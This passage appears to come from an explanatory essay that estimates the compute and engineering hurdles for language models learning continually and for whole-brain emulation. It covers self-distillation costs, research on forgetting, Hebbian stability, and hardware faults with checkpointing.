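Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as many FLOP as ordinary training and four times as long. The questions and answers contained about five times as much text as the articles. At those ratios, one pass over a day's 190,000 tokens would take Llama

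190,000 × 6 × 4.05×10^11 × 5 × 2.5 = 5.8×10^18 FLOP.

Spread over an eight-hour night, that is 0.2 petaflop/s (2×10^14), far more than running Llama in conversation requires but well within the rated speed of one accelerator. The required rate would rise in proportion to the number of passes.

The amount of arithmetic is therefore not the main obstacle. Shenfeld and colleagues say that some earlier abilities are still lost, and three skills are far fewer than a person learns in a year. On a model with 3 billion parameters, the method also did worse than ordinary training, because a small model learns too little from examples in its context to be a good teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) examines failures of related methods in models that reason before they answer.

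*Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) compares twenty models and traces forgetting in the open ones to particular layers. It claims up to 94.2 per cent success for a remedy that restricts which changes training can make, but this is a best case from a single study. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) cites other work that replays old examples during training, adds separate modules for new skills, or builds models that memorise as they run. None of these results shows a language model learning from daily experience for a year without losing older abilities.

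### A day and a year of computing

Running for longer doesn't change the speed a computer needs, only the total number of operations.

| Speed | FLOP in a day | FLOP in a year | Time to match Llama's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 petaflop/s (10^15) | 8.6×10^19 | 3.2×10^22 | 1,200 years |
| 10,000 petaflop/s (10^19) | 8.6×10^23 | 3.2×10^26 | 44 days |

At the higher speed, one mind would use more computation in two months than Meta used to train Llama. The computer would have to run only that mind all year.

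### Keeping a learning network stable

Simple Hebbian rules tend to be unstable because a strong synapse makes the receiving neuron fire, which strengthens the synapse further. Modellers add limits and correcting mechanisms, but small imbalances can take a long time to show. If a rule strengthened synapses by an average of 0.01 per cent per second, they would grow by only 0.04 per cent in four seconds, the length of the human-scale run by Lu and colleagues, but more than 5,000-fold in a day.

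Rewiring needs a similar balance between creating and removing synapses. *A flexible framework for structural plasticity in GPU-accelerated sparse spiking neural networks* (2025) describes a program that does both while the simulation runs. After its designers dropped a fixed limit on the number of inputs per neuron, they had to make removal 50 times more likely to maintain the balance.

An emulation has to keep behaving like a healthy person, but it doesn't have to match the original brain spike by spike for days. Tiny differences soon lead to different activity, as they would between two copies of one brain. Sustained healthy behavior is harder to test than a match between spikes. ZAPBench, one of the field's most advanced benchmarks, tests how well models predict only 30 seconds of activity in a larval zebrafish.

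Slow simulations make such problems very hard to fix. If a fault appears only after a week of brain time, each test takes a week on a real-time machine and 15 months on one that runs 65 times slower. Similarly, Wang and Aimone want simulations to run much faster than real time because many neurological conditions develop over weeks and months. Developers may therefore need a faster machine than the finished emulation does. For example, checking a year of stability in a month takes a machine that runs twelve times faster than real time.

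### Hardware failures and saved copies

Large computers break down often. Unexpected faults interrupted Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B, which used up to 16,384 H100 chips, 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, faults would occur about every six hours with the 8,300 accelerators in the event-driven memory example and about every 12 minutes with the 250,000 in the time-step version.

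The usual protection is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the machine's state from which the program can restart. Saving more often takes more time, but saving less often loses more work after a fault. A standard approximation for the best interval is

time between checkpoints = √(2 × time to save × average time between faults).

If storage accepts 5 terabytes per second, saving 2.4 petabytes takes 8 minutes. With a fault every six hours, the program should save about every 77 minutes and would lose roughly a fifth of its time to saving and repeated work. The computer would have to run about a quarter faster than real time to keep up. With a fault every 12 minutes, this method would hardly work.

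Copying each chip's data into the memory of another chip is faster and might take a second or two, but it needs twice as much memory. The emulated person would also forget less. After a restart from storage, they would lose the last 40 minutes or so on average, unless the program had recorded everything they saw and heard and could replay it. A language model with fixed weights is much easier to protect, because only its context changes.

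### Input and a body

Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2008 that an emulation would need continuous interaction with its surroundings, because losing sensation or movement impairs real brains. A language model doesn't need this and can sit idle between messages for any length of time.

There is more disagreement about how closely a simulated body must match the original. A person's movements are tuned to the length and weight of their own limbs, and hormones affect their moods and drives. But people lose limbs or receive artificial inner ears without losing their memories or becoming someone else. Zanichelli and colleagues present both views and expect experiments to settle the question. An adequate body seems enough to meet the four conditions if the emulation can learn to use it. An emulation without plasticity couldn't adapt, so it would need a much closer copy of the original body.

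Simulating the body should add little computation. Physics programs such as MuJoCo can simulate a simple humanoid in real time on an ordinary processor, and one graphics card can draw a detailed scene. Turning images into nerve signals would take another 0.01 to 0.1 petaflop/s (10^13 to 10^14) per eye, based on the two retina networks that Carlsmith examined. That extra computation matters if a brain needs 1 petaflop/s but is negligible if it needs 10,000.

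The input also has to arrive at the emulation's own speed. An emulation running ten times faster than real time would need a simulated world, because a camera in the real world would supply only one second of images for every ten seconds of emulated time.
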